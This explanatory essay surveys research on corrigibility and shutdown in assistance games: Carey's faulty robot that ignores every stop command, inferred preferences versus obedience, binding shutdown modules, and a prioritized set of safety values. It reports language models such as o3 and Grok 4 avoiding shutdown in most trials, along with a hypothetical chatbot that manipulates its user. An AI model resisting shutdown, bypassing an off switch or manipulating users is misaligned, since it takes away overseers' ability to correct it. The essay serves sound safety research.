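In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examined what happens when the robot's model contains a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for this kind of assistance game. In one scenario, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The person recommends an action, and the robot assumes the person's recommendations are right more than 99% of the time.

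In 90% of cases the robot has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a programmer's sign error has turned it into 2 + 52θ, and the robot doesn't consider that it might be wrong.

| θ | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action, value to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so it takes that action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases this loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Even with perfect recommendations, the expected value is 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05. A robot that always took the safe action would earn 1.

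Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the robot has started on the risky path. The order makes no difference, because the faulty robot compares 0 with 2 or 54 and continues.

More evidence doesn't help either. The robot could learn θ perfectly and still be wrong, because the true value of −50 isn't among its hypotheses. A stop doesn't even teach it about θ. The robot assumes that people give the best order almost every time and otherwise choose at random. Continuing looks best under both values of θ, so a stop is equally improbable under both and has a Bayes factor of 1. The robot therefore treats every stop as a slip, however many it receives.

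Carey notes that a robot with the correct reward function can fail in the same way if its prior gives θ = 1 too little probability. Once it is on the risky path, the robot should shut down if the probability of θ = 1 exceeds 1/26. If each stop command is independent evidence with a Bayes factor of 99, a robot that starts at one in 10,000 obeys the second command, and one that starts at one in a million obeys the third. A robot that starts at zero never obeys. Mixing in a uniform prior would make that zero positive, but it can't correct the sign error, because there every hypothesis the robot considers has the wrong reward.

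### When inferred preferences beat obedience

A robot that obeys every order also carries out the mistaken ones. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares such a robot with one that infers the person's preferences from their orders and acts on them. An action's reward is modeled as a weighted sum of its features, with weights the robot has to learn. If its model is correct, a robot that acts on the average of its posterior over the weights does at least as well as an obedient one, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It can recognize an order that doesn't fit what the person generally wants because it has learned from past orders. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains over an obedient one, although it also learns more slowly.

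A wrong model can reverse this result. When Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten features and left some out of the robot's model, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. A model can also rule out an order altogether. If three actions have features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), no weights make the middle one best, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. The order may still be sensible if the person also cares about something the model omits. In the simulations, adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still reached the maximum advantage in the end.

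Milli and colleagues also found an advantage in ignoring the prior, as tempering does at λ = 0. A robot that uses only the likelihood obeys the person's first order whenever any other robot of this type would. It also doesn't need to know the person's rationality, β. The probability of an order depends only on β times the weights, so a wrong β rescales the estimated weights without changing which action is best. For a robot with a prior, a wrong β also changes how much the orders count relative to the prior, which can change the action.

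Their proposal for detecting a wrong model relies on this obedience to first orders. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten rounds in the simulations). For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received. If that action often differs from the order, its model is probably missing something, so it goes on obeying. Otherwise it starts to act on its own inferences. When the model was missing features, this robot earned more than one without the test, and when none were missing it did just as well. In a repeated version of Carey's game, the test should also reveal the sign error before the error does harm, because if θ = 1, the person keeps recommending the safe action, which is never best under the faulty reward function.

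Carey objects that the test misses errors that don't affect the robot's predictions. Suppose the robot's model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and the robot always carries out the bad one. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the test, but it does the wrong thing forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every stop command.

### Repairing the belief or binding the command

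Designers could make a stop command effective by repairing the robot's beliefs. With a broader prior, more features and a better model of human error, the robot would give the command its proper weight, and the car could still ignore the toddler. Carey doubts that designers can do this thoroughly enough. The robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, and any approximations would need to be free of serious bugs.

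Even a correct belief may not be enough to justify overriding a stop command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a robot has information the person lacks, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. Avoiding shutdown raises the expected reward if the robot's model is right, but a person without that information may be unable to tell this robot from one that is mistaken.

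The alternative is to make the assistant obey a stop command whatever it believes. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for when every other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. He recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that detects a shutdown command and overrides the robot's decisions. In his game, the person can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky path. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, which makes the expected value positive again, at 0.9.

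In the kitchen, making the stop command binding loses little if the assistant's belief is accurate. If the assistant is 99.9% confident that coffee is right, obeying stops it would otherwise have ignored loses about 0.001 per morning on average. If coffee is really right on only 90% of mornings, ignoring those stops loses 0.88 per morning. The comparison assumes that stopping is harmless, which isn't true of a car in fast traffic.

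A binding stop command also gives the robot a reason to avoid receiving it. When Carey lets the faulty robot bypass the point where the person can shut it down, the robot does so, and the loss of 50 recurs. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot shut down and achieve nothing. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the button slightly raises its reward. The robot therefore also needs an incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

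### Conditions for safe shutdown

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what both approaches require. For the binding approach, they define *shutdown instructability*, which has three conditions. The robot must shut down whenever the person requests it. It must ensure that the person is vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever it is better for them given what they know. Shutting the robot down must also do no harm on average, which prevents it from making itself indispensable. A robot that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the person.

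The belief-based approach aims at *shutdown alignment*, which requires the robot to shut down whenever a vigilant person would request it, even if nobody does. A shutdown-aligned robot also follows the shutdown requests that actually arise, and keeps the person vigilant, if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't shut down in every case
- its decision determines whether shutdown happens
- when the person requests shutdown, or might fail to request it when they should, the robot's information leaves some chance that shutdown is better
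- shutting it down does no harm on average

Carey's example of a faulty robot shows why the third condition matters. The robot is certain that continuing is better, so a request to stop can't change that belief.

Shutdown alignment, which means that a system shuts down exactly when the user would want it to, needs less supervision but leaves the user with less control. Carey and Everitt describe a shutdown-aligned chatbot that manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite. If the user's values changed so that they simply wanted the chatbot to obey, it would still disobey.

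Instructability protects the person's control but requires constant supervision. It is also hard to build, because the definitions of vigilance and harmless shutdown depend on the person's true utility function. A designer who knew that function could have the robot maximize it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as penalizing large or irreversible effects and having AI advisers debate a plan's merits, but they don't prove that these are good enough.

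### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent that decides when to defer without using the person's utility function. The agent has five separate objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. It maximizes their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh a higher one.

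Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so acting earns 14 fewer points than waiting there. Acting could gain at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points from truthfulness, side effects and the task. A sign error in the task reward wouldn't change this, because the reward would still lie between −1 and 1.

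An agent that waits for approval must interrupt the person before every action, even when it is rightly confident. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the person can approve something harmful. Nayebi proves that neither deference nor benefit to the person implies the other, and that the design benefits the person if they are vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average, which are two of Carey and Everitt's conditions.

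In practice, the agent would have to learn its objectives from data. Nayebi shows that in a single step, the probability of a safety violation is at most proportional to the errors in learning and planning. But two of the safety objectives, concerning the off switch and irreversible effects, depend on the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do, so wrong beliefs can still cause problems there. If someone tampers with the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever become unsafe, though it is still possible to check over a limited number of steps.

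### What this means for language-model priors

All of these results are theoretical, and none uses a language-model prior. Carey's game has two possible values of θ, and Milli and colleagues drew preferences from a normal distribution. Carey's argument applies to any prior that gives the true reward zero probability, but it doesn't show how often a language model's prior would do this. Assistance games also usually assume that the person knows the robot's prior, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains. A kitchen user wouldn't know that the assistant had given broth a one-in-a-thousand chance, or how many stop commands it would take to change that estimate.

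The experiments on language models and shutdown test whether a model avoids being shut down, not how it responds when a stop command contradicts its belief about a person's goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved math problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence that models would resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic, and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can greatly reduce performance.

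The DeepMind result suggests that some of the models had misjudged what the user wanted, since a clearer request made them stop. But neither experiment measured the models' beliefs about the user's goals, so the experiments can't show whether a strong prior caused the resistance.
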